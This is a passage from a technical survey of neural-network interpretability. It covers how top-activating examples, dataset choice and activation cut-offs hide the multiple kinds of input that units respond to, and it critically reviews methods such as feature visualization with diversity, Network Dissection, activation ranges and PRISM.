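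The photographs can mislead as well. Nguyen and colleagues report that even the "ostrich" class unit had clusters of leopards and lizards. But the image collection holds only about 50 ostriches, so if they took the top 1,000 images for this unit too, about 950 must have shown something else. A lizard cluster therefore needn't mean that lizards excite the unit strongly. More convincingly, they observe that the top nine images for a class unit usually include at least one from another class, although about 50 of the right class were available. When the search began from a cluster of wild dogs, cows and giraffes, it still produced an ostrich, with no trace of the other animals.

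### Making the pictures differ

The next year, *Feature Visualization* judged that this approach had had limited success and offered a simpler one. It creates several pictures of a unit at once and rewards them for being different from each other, so it needs no clustering. For pictures $x_1, \dots, x_n$, the search maximizes

$$\sum_a u(x_a) \;-\; \mu \sum_a \sum_{b \ne a} \frac{G_a \cdot G_b}{\lVert G_a\rVert\, \lVert G_b\rVert}$$

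The first sum is the usual objective. The second is the diversity term, and $\mu$ sets its weight. $G_a$ is a table that records how strongly each pair of channels in a layer is active at the same places in picture $a$:

$$G_a[i,j] = \sum_{p} h_i(p)\, h_j(p)$$

Here $h_i(p)$ is the activation of channel $i$ at position $p$. The fraction is 1 when two pictures have the same mix of channels and 0 when they share no active channels. Suppose one channel detects fur and another detects curves. A picture of pure fur and a picture of pure curves would score 0, while pure fur and an even mixture of separate fur and curve regions would score about 0.71. Because the table adds up all positions, moving the fur to another corner doesn't change the score. The method therefore measures differences in texture and style more than differences in layout.

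For one unit of InceptionV1, a search without the diversity term produced eyes and downward curves, which suggested that the unit detected the top of a dog's head. With the term, some pictures had no eyes and one had upward curves. That label was therefore too narrow, and the unit seemed to respond to fur texture in general. The photographs that activated it were broadly consistent with this, and included a spoon whose texture and colour resembled fur. Another unit responded to several kinds of ball, and a third responded to cats, foxes and cars, which makes it the only one of the three that looks polysemantic.

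*Feature Visualization* warns that pushing the generated images to differ from one another can add features unrelated to the unit, such as eyes, and may not separate the unit's responses into natural groups, such as soccer balls and tennis balls.

Another way to get different pictures is to specify in advance what each should show. Ju, Park and Lee (2023), in *NeuroInspect*, search for an image that activates a chosen neuron and also looks like a chosen class. Writing $\ell_c(x)$ for the score of class $c$, and $s_c(x)$ for how well the image matches a text prompt for that class according to the image-and-text model CLIP, they maximize

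$$\big(s_c(x) + \epsilon\big)\,\big(u(x) + \gamma\, \ell_c(x)\big)$$

where $\gamma$ limits the influence of the class score and $\epsilon$ is a constant that keeps CLIP from dominating. They then mask the parts of the image where the neuron is barely active. This is class-conditional visualization.

One neuron near the output of the classifier ResNet-18 responds to spiders, but the photographs that activate it most didn't show this. Generating a picture conditioned on a spider class revealed this response. However, the objective would put a spider in the picture even if the neuron didn't respond to spiders. The mask and the neuron's activation on the finished picture help guard against being misled by this. A stronger test would be to generate a second spider picture without trying to excite the neuron, and check whether the neuron's activation is much lower. The user also has to think of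 the class first, or pick it from the neuron's connections to the output, so the method can still miss a kind of input that corresponds to no class.

### Photographs, drawings and written names

CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match images with their captions, has units that respond to several kinds of input. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) describe a neuron near CLIP's output that responds to photographs of spiders and of Spider-Man in costume, to drawings of Spider-Man, and to the written word "spider". The word reaches the neuron as an image of letters, since the half of CLIP that contains it takes only pixels as input. A face detector in InceptionV1, an older network, responded to photographs of faces but hardly at all to drawings of them.

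OpenAI describes these neurons as extreme cases of the multifaceted neurons Nguyen and colleagues studied. Most neurons in the version of CLIP the team examined were easy to interpret in this way. To show the different facets of a neuron, the team built on the diversity term and steered each picture towards a theme that people choose, as with class-conditional visualization, such as faces, text, logos or architecture.

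These extra response clusters can change what the model does. One neuron responds to both piggy banks and the string "$$$", and OpenAI reports that activating it with the string made CLIP classify a dog as a piggy bank. Someone who had named the neuron from its piggy bank pictures would not have predicted this error, even though both clusters relate to money. Handwritten text can also fool the model in ordinary photographs. Other neurons have associations that their names would hide, such as a "Middle East" neuron that is also associated with terrorism.

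The team also looked for a San Francisco neuron and found none, although CLIP often recognizes photographs taken there. A model can evidently use a concept that has no unit of its own, so it may represent a goal even if an auditor finds no unit for it.

Goh and colleagues compared the Spider-Man neuron with neurons in the human brain. *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain* (Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues, 2005) described neurons in the medial temporal lobe, a region involved in memory, that fire for very different pictures of the same thing. The recordings came from electrodes in the brains of people with epilepsy. One neuron responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, to images of her as Catwoman and to the letters of her name. Another responded to the Sydney Opera House and the words "Sydney Opera", but also to the Baha'i Temple, according to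 *Single-Cell Recognition Research Finds a Halle Berry Neuron* (2005), a statement from the University of California, Los Angeles.

Some human neurons named after one person also responded to other people. The "Jennifer Aniston neuron" responded to seven pictures of her and to none of 80 pictures of other people and things, according to the review *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe*. However, *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition* reports that it also responded to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in the television series *Friends*. Another neuron, which fired for Oprah Winfrey's picture and for her written and spoken name, fired more weakly for Whoopi Goldberg, according to *An extension of the localist representation theory*. CLIP has no neuron specific to Jennifer Aniston either, but its neuron for *Friends* fires for her.

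Neuroscientists can show a patient only a limited number of pictures, so what they find depends heavily on which ones they choose. *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep* reports 314 neurons that responded to exactly one picture, of which 86 (27%) also responded to the matching written name. The paper notes that a neuron that responded to nothing might have proved selective if the patient had seen the right picture. For the same reason, a neuron that responded to one picture might also have responded to something the patient never saw. The human recordings make it less likely that only artificial networks have neurons that respond to several related kinds of input, but they don't show that CLIP's neurons work in the same way or arise for the same reason.

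### Vision transformers

These observations come from convolutional networks, except for the human recordings and the early experiments of Erhan and colleagues. Early units in convolutional networks respond only to small regions of an image. Vision transformers divide an image into patches, and distant patches can exchange information from the first layer. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) extended activation maximization to the intermediate layers of vision transformers as well as their outputs.

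*From Colors to Classes* (2025) found that several transformers progress from simple to complex features through their layers, as convolutional networks do, although a transformer could in principle learn complex features in its first layers. The images that most activated neurons were mostly plain colours and patterns in the early layers, objects and places in the last layer, and a mixture of these in the middle layers. An automatic measure of image complexity, applied to each neuron's top five images, rose steadily through the layers in every model except DINOv2, where it peaked in the middle and dipped before rising again. This only partly matches the trend that Nguyen and colleagues described, because a neuron can respond to a single kind of complex image.

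Gupta and Kumar (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, tried to count directly the kinds of input each channel responds to in the convolutional network ResNet-50. They clustered the 50 image patches that most activated each channel and found stronger clustering in the last block of layers than in the one before, mostly into two or three groups. This is weak evidence, partly because they tried only two to five clusters per channel, so they could never find just one. To estimate how much clustering would arise by chance, they rotated all the data points together, but a rotation leaves every distance unchanged and so cannot remove any clusters. Their index also gives higher scores to clusters that match image classes, which favours later layers.

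One of their experiments even suggests that a channel's two clusters don't both activate it strongly. For ten channels, they replaced the most activating patch of an image with another patch. A patch from the same cluster raised the activation, but a patch from the other cluster lowered it significantly. If both did activate the channel strongly, the second patch should have kept the activation fairly high.

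Transformers provide clearer individual examples. *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?* (2025) describes a neuron in a transformer version of CLIP that responds to both circles and squares, and to pink and red, but only weakly to an image with just a triangle. The paper attributes this to superposition, although the responses alone can't establish the cause. *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) examines models that take both images and text as input. It finds that some neurons respond to only one kind of input, while others respond to both, usually for the same concept. Those that respond to both resemble CLIP's spider neuron, except that these models receive words as text rather than as pictures of letters.

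In *DUNE*, Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026) provide broader evidence from DINOv2. They take the image patches that most activate a neuron and measure how much each neuron in the previous layer contributed to each activation, multiplying the earlier neuron's activation by the connection weight. They then cluster the patches by these contributions, so patches that activate the neuron through different earlier neurons fall into different groups. The clustering algorithm determines the number of groups, so researchers don't have to choose it in advance. The patches for one neuron formed two groups, and those for another formed four.

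This partly answers the objection that clusters might exist only in the data, because these groups depend on how the network produces the activation. They still don't distinguish facets of one concept from unrelated concepts, since a network could easily use different earlier neurons to detect red peppers and green ones.

Bağcı and colleagues also tested how well a single concept predicts a neuron's activation across a set of new photographs, including those that activate it weakly. For the original neurons, the correlation between predicted and actual activation averaged 0.10. When they divided each neuron into parts according to its groups, the average rose to 0.34 for the parts. Mixed responses therefore seem to account for some of the poor prediction, but a correlation of 0.34 is still low. The parts may contain further mixtures, or they may track something that no single phrase describes.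 The groups come only from patches that activate each neuron strongly, so a kind of input that activates a neuron moderately would not get its own group.

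## How the choice of dataset and cut-off hides kinds of input

Suppose that a unit responds to two kinds of input, A and B, and that somebody looks for them in a dataset of 100,000 inputs. A thousand of these are of kind A, and the unit's activations on them follow a bell curve with a mean of 8 and a standard deviation of 1. Another thousand are of kind B, with a mean of 6 and the same spread. On the remaining 98,000, the activation stays below 5. These are the numbers to expect in different parts of the list:

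| Inputs examined | Kind A | Kind B | Share of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 20 | 19.97 | 0.03 | 0.1% |
| Top 500 (the top 0.5%) | 480 | 20 | 4% |
| All with an activation above 5 | 999 | 841 | 46% |

Someone who reads the top 20 examples will see only A about 97% of the time. Typically, more than 100 examples of A come before the first B. But B accounts for 46% of the activations above 5, and someone who drew 20 of those at random would miss B about once in 200,000 attempts.

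Researchers still describe units from the top of such lists, and even methods that write several descriptions for one unit often sample only its highest percentiles. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026), a method for explaining sparse features, ranks each feature's examples by their highest activation and keeps at most 12. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) studies features from a crosscoder, which is similar to a sparse autoencoder but rewrites the activations of several layers or models together. For each feature, a language model received the ten tokens with the highest activations and 15 with an activation of zero. It was instructed to describe the main pattern in fewer than 20 words and not to list possible explanations, so it would have had to leave out A or B even if both had reached the top ten.

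Some recent work also samples inputs below the top examples. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) includes some documents that activate a feature least and some that don't activate it at all. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) combines up to ten top examples with five from each quarter of the feature's nonzero activations. Whether this second method would reveal B depends on how the unit responds to the other 98,000 inputs. If the unit is exactly zero on them, as a sparse feature might be, half of its nonzero activations come from B, and the sample will almost certainly contain several. If the unit is slightly active on all of them, B makes up only 4% of the top quarter and none of the rest, so five draws from the top quarter would miss B about 82% of the time.

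If the dataset contains no B, no cut-off will show that the unit responds to it, and a larger sample from the same source won't help if B is absent there too. Even if the source contains B, it may be too rare to find. If one input in a million is B, a random sample of a million inputs will miss it 37% of the time, and it takes about three million to reduce that risk to 5%.

### A neuron whose meaning changes with the corpus

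Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, showed how much the corpus can matter. BERT is a language model from Google that converts text into lists of numbers for use in other tasks. The researchers ran it on 624,712 sentences from four corpora:

- 164,246 questions from the website Quora
- 58,645 passages from Wikipedia, taken from a question-answering dataset
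- 203,736 items from a random subset of Wikipedia
- 198,085 sentences from online novels

For each sentence, they recorded the 768 numbers that BERT's final layer produces at a marker placed before the first word. They treated each number as a neuron and looked at the sentences where it was highest.

On Quora, the top sentences for neuron 221 were questions about the meaning of songs, such as Eric Clapton's "Angel". In the question-answering passages, they were descriptions of historical events that began with a date. In the novels, they described characters taking something out of a briefcase, a pocket or a coat. Someone who used only one of these datasets would have arrived at a clear, plausible description of the neuron and had no reason to doubt it.

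To find out how common this was, Bolukbasi and colleagues showed annotators sets of ten sentences and asked whether the sentences in each set had anything in common. Each set contained either the top ten sentences for a randomly chosen neuron, the top ten for a random direction (an arbitrary weighted mixture of all 768 neurons), or ten random sentences. Two annotators judged each set, knowing which corpus it came from but not how the researchers had chosen the sentences.

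| Sentences shown | Number annotated | Both annotators found a pattern | Annotators disagreed | Average number of sentences in the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% | 6.8 |
| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% | 6.9 |
| Ten random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% | 5.1 |

Across the four corpora, the neurons had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns each. That average may come from fewer than 25 different neurons. The counts for the separate corpora (5, 8, 6 and 6) add up to 25, which suggests that a neuron viewed in two corpora was counted twice. Annotators also differed in how readily they saw patterns. One found 23 patterns in 40 sets, and another found 40 patterns in 25 sets.

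A new pattern in a new corpus does not always mean a new response cluster. Every corpus has ten sentences that activate a neuron most, even if none of them activates it strongly. When Bolukbasi and colleagues compared the top ten sentences from pairs of corpora, they found that in 62% of cases every top sentence from one corpus had a higher activation than every top sentence from the other. Some of the apparent extra meanings may therefore be patterns in sentences that activate the neuron only weakly.

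### Where the patterns come from

Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguish three ways BERT could represent a concept such as mathematics. The concept is global if mathematical sentences become steadily more common along some direction in activation space, whatever the starting point. It is dataset-level if such a direction works only in the region that one corpus occupies. It is local if mathematical sentences lie close together but no direction leads to more and more of them.

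A local concept can make a neuron's top ten sentences misleading. The ten northernmost people in a country probably live in the same village and may share a dialect, but "north" does not mean that dialect. Similarly, BERT places similar sentences close together, so the neighbours of the sentence with the highest activation may also be in the top ten. The neuron need not represent what these sentences share. Each corpus occupies its own region of activation space, and a simple linear classifier could usually identify a sentence's corpus from its BERT activations. The top ten from each corpus therefore come from a different group of neighbouring sentences.

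To test this explanation, the researchers measured how closely the similarities among a neuron's top sentences matched the similarities between those sentences and their nearest neighbours in the full space. The score averaged 0.026 for sets with a pattern and 0.010 for sets without one. The difference is unlikely to be chance ($p = 0.0004$), but both scores are low on a scale that runs to 1. This is evidence that neighbourhoods contribute to the patterns, but weaker evidence for the paper's conclusion that patterns arise primarily from them.

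A few unusual sentences also appear in the top-ten lists of many neurons. In the Quora dataset, a question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was in the top ten for 56 of the 768 neurons, and the 1% of sentences farthest from the others filled 48% of all top-ten places. These outliers don't explain the whole illusion, because it persisted when the researchers removed the most distant 10% of sentences.

They also found some evidence of global concepts. They sorted the sentences of each corpus by a neuron's activation, divided them into five equal groups, and checked whether the frequency of a word rose or fell steadily from group to group. In a single corpus, chance alone would produce such a trend in 1.7% of cases. Between 23% and 30% of neuron-word pairs passed the test within a single corpus, but only 1.9% passed in all four. That is far more than chance would produce, so some directions keep part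 of their meaning across corpora. But the words that passed most often were "can", "is", "are" and "that", which give little indication of a sentence's subject.

### What the illusion proves about neurons

Random directions produced patterns as often as neurons did. There is no reason to think that an arbitrary mixture of 768 numbers detects anything, so a clear pattern among the top ten sentences is poor evidence that a neuron does. This result is strong evidence that reading top examples is unreliable, but weaker evidence about the neurons themselves. It doesn't show that neuron 221 detects three things, because a random direction could have appeared to do the same.

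The choice to study BERT's final output probably contributed to this. Its 768 numbers don't each pass through the kind of nonlinear function that aligned features with single neurons in Elhage and colleagues' toy networks, so there is less reason to expect any one of them to match a concept. Bolukbasi and colleagues believe the illusion also occurs in earlier layers, but they looked at only two, and informally.

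In *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024) argue that researchers can reduce the risk by choosing different neurons and a more varied corpus. They focused on "next-token neurons" in the language models GPT-2 and Pythia. The output weights of such a neuron closely match one token in the vocabulary and push the model towards predicting it, so the neuron's role should depend less on the context. They drew 10,000 prompts from the Pile, a collection that includes code, books and academic writing, and kept the 20 that activated each neuron most. In all 50 cases they tabulated, the top prompts came from at least two of the Pile's component datasets, and in most cases they came from three to five.

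This is a reasonable argument, but Neo and colleagues didn't test it by comparing separate corpora. They accept that the illusion could still occur if a neuron reaches its highest activations only in one type of text, and they didn't study lower activations. One of their examples also shows that a neuron with a consistent output can have several kinds of input. A neuron that promotes the word "number" fires in phrases like "debuted at number one" and "passport number", and different parts of the model activate it in the two cases. It resembles Shone and Dunlap's "John" neuron in this way.

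A varied corpus also helps less if all its texts are ranked in one short list. In the example above, A and B were in the same dataset, but B didn't reach the top 20. In the 62% of comparisons where Bolukbasi and colleagues found no overlap between two corpora, a combined top ten would have come entirely from one of them. It is therefore safer to make a separate list for each corpus and to report the activations as well as the sentences.

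The corpus also affects how researchers later judge descriptions. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), a study of how description scores vary with the scoring procedure, notes that the corpus determines which sparse features can be scored. A feature that never fires in the corpus is left out of the average instead of lowering it.

### Descriptions that cover the whole range

The choice of cut-off has a similar effect within a single dataset. Network Dissection, a widely used method from 2017, names units in image networks with the help of photographs in which people have outlined and labelled objects, parts and colours. It marks the places in each photograph where a unit's activation is in its top 0.5%, and compares this marked area $M$ with the area $S$ that carries a given label:

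$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{|M \cap S|}{|M \cup S|}$$

The score is 1 if the two areas coincide and 0 if they don't overlap. The unit's label is the concept with the highest score. A later version, Compositional Explanations, allows the label to be a short formula such as "street AND NOT car", but keeps the same cut-off.

La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, removed the cut-off. They divided all of a unit's nonzero activations into five ranges with k-means clustering, then searched for the best formula of up to three concepts in each range. The original search took about an hour per unit for a single range, which would have been too slow. By estimating scores before calculating them exactly, they reduced the average number of formulas to check from about 39,700 to 129, and the time to less than two minutes.

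The main results come from the last layer of ResNet18, an image classifier trained to recognize places. One neuron detected streets in increasingly specific contexts as its activation rose. Neuron 368 had different labels in different activation ranges, including windmill, closet and amusement park. Someone who looked only at the highest range would have found only one of these.

The lowest activations usually meant little. The best formula was something like "black OR blue OR grey" for 93% of units in the lowest range, 37% in the second-lowest, 1% in the third and none in the two highest. An untrained network gave the same kind of formulas, so they are probably what the search returns when there is nothing to find.

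La Rosa and colleagues inspected 128 units by hand and judged about 85% of them polysemantic across all five ranges. The earlier study behind Compositional Explanations found 31% in the highest range alone. Part of this rise is unavoidable, because five ranges offer more chances to find unrelated concepts than one. If each range had an independent 31% chance of mixing unrelated concepts, about 84% of units would do so in at least one range. The 85% therefore doesn't show that lower ranges are more mixed than the highest one. This calculation is rough because the ranges aren't really independent, and La Rosa and colleagues say that the judgements are subjective.

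The labels are also rough. In the highest range, the average IoU was only 0.09, meaning that the overlap between the labelled and active areas was less than a tenth of their combined area. The result also depends on which concepts are available as labels. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) gives an example from a bird classifier, where one range of one neuron received different descriptions depending on whether the available concepts were whole-bird properties, such as colour and species, or parts of birds. The description fitted best when both kinds of concept were available.

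Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, object that up to 15 concepts in five separate formulas are hard to understand. They describe a neuron with a single weighted sum instead:

$$s(x) = \sum_i w_i\, P(c_i \mid x)$$

$P(c_i \mid x)$ is the probability that image $x$ contains concept $c_i$. This probability comes from human labels or from a model that matches images with text. The procedure chooses up to ten concepts and their weights so that $s(x)$ predicts the neuron's activation as closely as possible on all images, including those with low activations.

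Neuron 136 in ResNet-50 shows the benefit of examining lower activations. Its highest activations come from snow and skiing, and its description begins with snowmobiles (weight 2.78), skis (2.60) and sleds (1.97). At lower activations, it responds to dogs and similar animals. Methods that looked only at the highest activations missed the dogs completely. The two clusters may be related, since sled dogs appear in photographs with snow, but the label "snow detector" still wouldn't lead anyone to expect the neuron's response to a dog on a lawn.

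Oikarinen and Weng tested their descriptions by using them to predict activations on new images. For ResNet-50, the correlation between predicted and actual activation averaged 0.38, compared with 0.19 for the best earlier method. They also replaced each neuron's activation with the prediction and measured how much this disturbed the network. On a scale where 1 means a perfect substitute and 0 means no better than always using the neuron's average, their descriptions scored 0.07 and the earlier ones at most 0.02, so even the better descriptions leave out most of what the neurons contribute.

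Fitting the weights to all images can miss rare kinds of input instead, because the procedure minimizes average error. A kind that appears in one image in a million has almost no influence on the weights. Looking at the whole range of activations helps find common kinds of input that activate the unit less strongly, such as B in the example, but does little to find rare ones.

### Activation ranges in language models

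Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, carried the idea over to language models and tested it by intervention. They start with texts that people have sorted into classes, such as news stories about world affairs, sports, business and technology. For each neuron and each class $c$, they calculate the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the neuron's activations, and assign the class this range:

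$$[\,\mu - 2.5\sigma,\ \mu + 2.5\sigma\,]$$

If the activations follow a bell curve, this covers nearly 99% of them. The researchers then try to make the model fail on one target class. They either set the neurons most active for that class to zero on every input, or set them to zero only when their activation falls within the target's range. These are the changes in accuracy, in percentage points, for the target class and for the remaining classes:

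| Model and dataset | Target: whole neurons | Target: range only | Others: whole neurons | Others: range only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, news | −87.1 | −84.9 | −15.5 | −6.3 |
| GPT-2, emotions | −73.5 | −73.7 | −10.3 | −4.4 |
| GPT-2, encyclopedia topics | −81.0 | −78.2 | −15.4 | −1.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, news | −93.4 | −93.5 | −66.0 | −48.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, emotions | −79.5 | −79.7 | −69.6 | −59.4 |
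| Llama-3.2-3B, encyclopedia topics | −99.2 | −98.6 | −91.2 | −66.3 |

Masking only a range of a neuron's activations damages performance on the target class about as much as masking the whole neuron, but damages performance on other classes less. It also does less harm to the model's general ability to predict text. Masking whole neurons raised Llama's perplexity, a measure of prediction error on ordinary text, from 7.0 to between 11.6 and 12.8, while masking ranges raised it only to about 8. The advantage remained when the researchers replaced activations with an average value instead of zero.

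Part of this result follows from the design. The range contains nearly all of the target's activations, so masking it should damage the target almost as much as masking the whole neuron. The other classes keep any activations outside the range, so the reduction in damage to them indicates how far the classes' ranges differ. For Llama, the damage to the other classes remained severe.

The ranges overlap a great deal in some models. In Llama, on emotions, 42% of the class pairs that Haider and colleagues compared across neurons overlapped by more than three quarters, and only 4% overlapped by less than a quarter. In BERT, on encyclopedia topics, 86% overlapped by less than a quarter. The two kinds of input in the opening example would also be hard to separate. A's range would run from 5.5 to 10.5 and B's from 3.5 to 8.5, so masking A's range would also silence the unit on about 69% of the B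 inputs.

Haider and colleagues call a neuron polysemantic if it is among the most active neurons for more than one class, judged by average absolute activation. This standard is loose, because a neuron that is strongly active on all text would qualify without distinguishing between classes. They also looked at stories from different parts of a neuron's activation range. For a Llama neuron associated with technology news, stories near the middle of the range were about computer chips, while those near the top also involved business, such as subscription plans for wireless internet. This suggests a gradual shift in meaning, but the evidence is ten stories at each point, and the language model that interpreted them knew the class names and where in the range the stories came from.

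The method can't detect a kind of input that nobody has labelled. If one class label covered both A and B, the method would give them a single range. Haider and colleagues report that nearly all neurons have roughly bell-shaped activations within a class, but this doesn't show that each class is a single kind of input for the neuron. Their test accepts any distribution whose cumulative curve stays within 10 percentage points of a bell curve, and an equal mixture of A and B would deviate by only about 2 points.

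Sparse features can have the same problem. In a further experiment on encyclopedia topics, masking whole sparse features increased perplexity by 6.2 to 9.5, while masking only the target topic's activation range increased it by less than 1. The features the researchers picked for a topic evidently also affected other predictions when their activations were outside that range.

### Do weaker activations matter?

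All this would matter little if networks mostly ignored their units' weaker activations. La Rosa and colleagues tested this by masking one range at a time and counting how often ResNet18 changed its prediction:

| Activations masked | Predictions that changed |
|---|---|
| Lowest range | 9.7% |
| Second range | 12.9% |
| Third range | 12.3% |
| Fourth range | 11.6% |
| Highest range | 13.8% |
| Top 0.5% only | 12.9% |

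The middle ranges affected predictions almost as often as the highest one. The lowest range also changed nearly 10% of predictions, even though its labels were usually no better than those from an untrained network. A range can evidently influence the output without representing any concept that the available labels describe. In the table, the top 0.5% of activations also had about as much effect as whole lower ranges, so strong activations have more effect individually.

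Oikarinen and Weng found a similar balance in ResNet-50. They set one channel at a time to zero, measured the change in accuracy and prediction error on each of 50,000 images, and added up the absolute changes. Then they calculated how much of the total came from the images that activated the channel most:

| Images, starting from the highest activation | Share of the channel's total effect |
|---|---|
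| Top 15 (0.03%) | 0.26% |
| Top 100 (0.2%) | 1.5% |
| Top 2% | 10% |
| Top 10% | 31% |
| Top 50% | 77% |

An image in the top 15 had almost nine times the average effect, but the top 15 together accounted for only about 0.25% of the channel's total effect. The measure gives somewhat too much weight to weak activations, since it adds up many tiny changes that may make no practical difference. Even so, a description based on 15 images leaves nearly all of the channel's effect unexamined.

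Tigges and colleagues found that neurons in a large language model exert most of their influence above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd, which seems to contradict this. They used a different model and measure, which may explain part of the disagreement. But even if they are right, the top 3% of a 100,000-input dataset contains 3,000 inputs. In the opening example, A and B together make up the top 2%, so B lies within the range that Tigges and colleagues consider important, but someone who reads only the top 20 inputs would still miss it.

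All these experiments average over ordinary inputs, so they are a poor guide to rare ones. Suppose a unit's activation falls between 5 and 7 on only one input in a million, where it reverses the model's output. Masking that range would change one prediction in a million, so by any of these measures the range would seem not to matter.

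## Methods that give a unit several descriptions, and how they score

Range-based methods can miss two kinds of input that activate a unit equally strongly, because both fall in the same range. Other methods sort the inputs into groups by what they have in common and describe each group separately. Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, do this for language models. Their method, PRISM, runs a model on a large web corpus cut into excerpts of 512 tokens and records a unit's average activation over each excerpt. It then has four steps:

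1. Take 1,000 excerpts spread evenly between the 99th and 100th percentiles of activation.
2. Use a separate model to turn each excerpt into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.
3. Divide the embeddings into $k = 5$ clusters with k-means.
4. Give a language model the 20 excerpts with the highest activation in each cluster, with the most activating words marked, and ask it for a short description of what they share.

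PRISM should find more kinds of input than someone who reads only the top 20 examples. In the earlier example, a unit's activations averaged 8 on inputs of kind A and 6 on inputs of kind B. The top 1% of that dataset contains about 841 inputs of kind A and 159 of kind B, which is probably enough for B to get a description. But PRISM leaves out any kind of input whose activations stay below the 99th percentile. Averaging activations over 512 tokens makes this more likely for a unit that responds to a single word.

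OpenAI listed one neuron in the language model GPT-2 XL as "possibly monosemantic". PRISM's descriptions of it included numbers and time periods, personal experiences or opinions, and indefinite articles. Numbers and indefinite articles both come before nouns, so the neuron may be responding to something grammatical that these seemingly unrelated descriptions only partly capture.

### Choosing the best of five descriptions

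PRISM scores a unit's set of descriptions in two ways. The polysemanticity score measures how similar the descriptions are to each other. If $s_i$ is the embedding of description $i$, the score is the average cosine similarity over all pairs:

$$\frac{2}{k(k-1)} \sum_{i<j} \frac{s_i \cdot s_j}{\lVert s_i\rVert\, \lVert s_j\rVert}$$

Despite the name, a low value means that the unit is more polysemantic.

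The description score measures whether a description is accurate. A language model writes ten texts that fit the description, and the researchers compare the unit's activations on these texts, $A_1$, with its activations on 1,000 random control texts, $A_0$:

$$\mathrm{AUC} = \frac{1}{|A_0|\,|A_1|} \sum_{a \in A_0} \sum_{b \in A_1} \mathbf{1}[a < b]$$

This is the proportion of pairs in which the text written to fit the description activates the unit more than the control text does. A useless description should score about 0.5. Kopf and colleagues also report the mean activation difference, which is the gap between the two averages divided by the standard deviation $\sigma_0$ of the control activations:

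$$\mathrm{MAD} = \frac{\bar{A}_1 - \bar{A}_0}{\sigma_0}$$

They compared PRISM with several methods that give each unit a single description, using about 60 units from each model. These are the average AUC scores:

| Units | Best single-description method | PRISM, average of five | PRISM, best of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, neurons | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, neurons | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.71 |
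| GPT-2 Small, sparse features | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Gemma 2, sparse features | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.54 |

On GPT-2 XL, PRISM's average description is about as good as the single description produced by the competing method. PRISM scores higher because only the best of its five descriptions is counted.

*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* tests how much choosing the best of several descriptions raises the score. When the researchers gave each GPT-2 XL neuron five descriptions written for other neurons, the average score was 0.52, close to chance, but the best of the five averaged 0.65. The single-description method scored about the same, at 0.64. PRISM's own 0.85 is well above both, so its descriptions do contain real information about the neurons, but the gap between 0.85 and 0.64 greatly overstates its advantage. Kopf and colleagues also found that using more clusters raised the best score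 and lowered the average. They attribute this to finer patterns, but choosing from a larger set would also raise the best score.

Neither the best score nor the average measures whether the five descriptions together cover everything the unit responds to. Five paraphrases of an accurate description of A would score well on both, even if none mentioned B. To test coverage, one could use all five descriptions together to predict the unit's activations on new texts.

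On sparse features, PRISM matched the best of the other methods on GPT-2 Small but scored below three single-description methods on Gemma 2, where its average was under 0.5. One possible reason for the low average is that the formula gives no credit for ties, so a pair of texts that both leave a sparse feature at zero counts as a failure. But those three methods were scored with the same formula and still did better.

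The polysemanticity score can also mislead when the descriptions are poor. For Llama, the five descriptions of a neuron were often almost as different from each other as descriptions of five random neurons. Their average AUC was only 0.52, so they may differ because most of them are wrong rather than because Llama's neurons are very polysemantic.

Some clusters don't seem to have a common theme. One description lists rope access, locations in Arkansas, probation terms and Nigerian aid, among other things.

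Seven people checked PRISM on eight units. They read the texts in each of a unit's five clusters, wrote their own labels, and rated how similar the labels were. Their ratings mostly agreed with PRISM's scores. For one GPT-2 XL neuron, a person's rating was 0.40 and PRISM's score was 0.38. This supports the way PRISM labels its clusters and compares the labels. But the participants started from PRISM's clusters, so they couldn't notice a kind of input that PRISM had missed.

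### Grouping inputs by meaning or by cause

NeuronScope also groups by meaning, but it groups pieces of an explanation instead of texts. A language model reads a neuron's most activating texts and drafts a broad explanation that keeps every plausible pattern. NeuronScope then splits this draft into single conditions and clusters them by the similarity of their embeddings. Finally, a language model rewrites each cluster's explanation over several rounds, using feedback on how well the explanation predicts the neuron's activations.

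Liu and colleagues found an average of 4.5 to 5.5 concepts per neuron in Llama-3.1-8B, depending on the layer, and 2.2 to 2.5 in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B. Rewriting raised the correlation between predicted and actual activations by about 0.05 to 0.10, such as from 0.453 to 0.508 in Llama's fifth layer. However, their main comparison tests NeuronScope with and without rewriting, using the same clusters both times, so it shows that feedback improves the wording but not that the clusters are right. If the first draft overlooks a kind of input, NeuronScope can't add a cluster for it later.

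Another approach is to group inputs by how the network processes them. Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024), in *PURE*, start with the 100 images that most activate a neuron near the output of an image classifier. For each image, they estimate how much every unit $i$ in the previous layer contributed to the neuron's activation:

$$R_i(x) = h_i(x)\, \frac{\partial u(x)}{\partial h_i}$$

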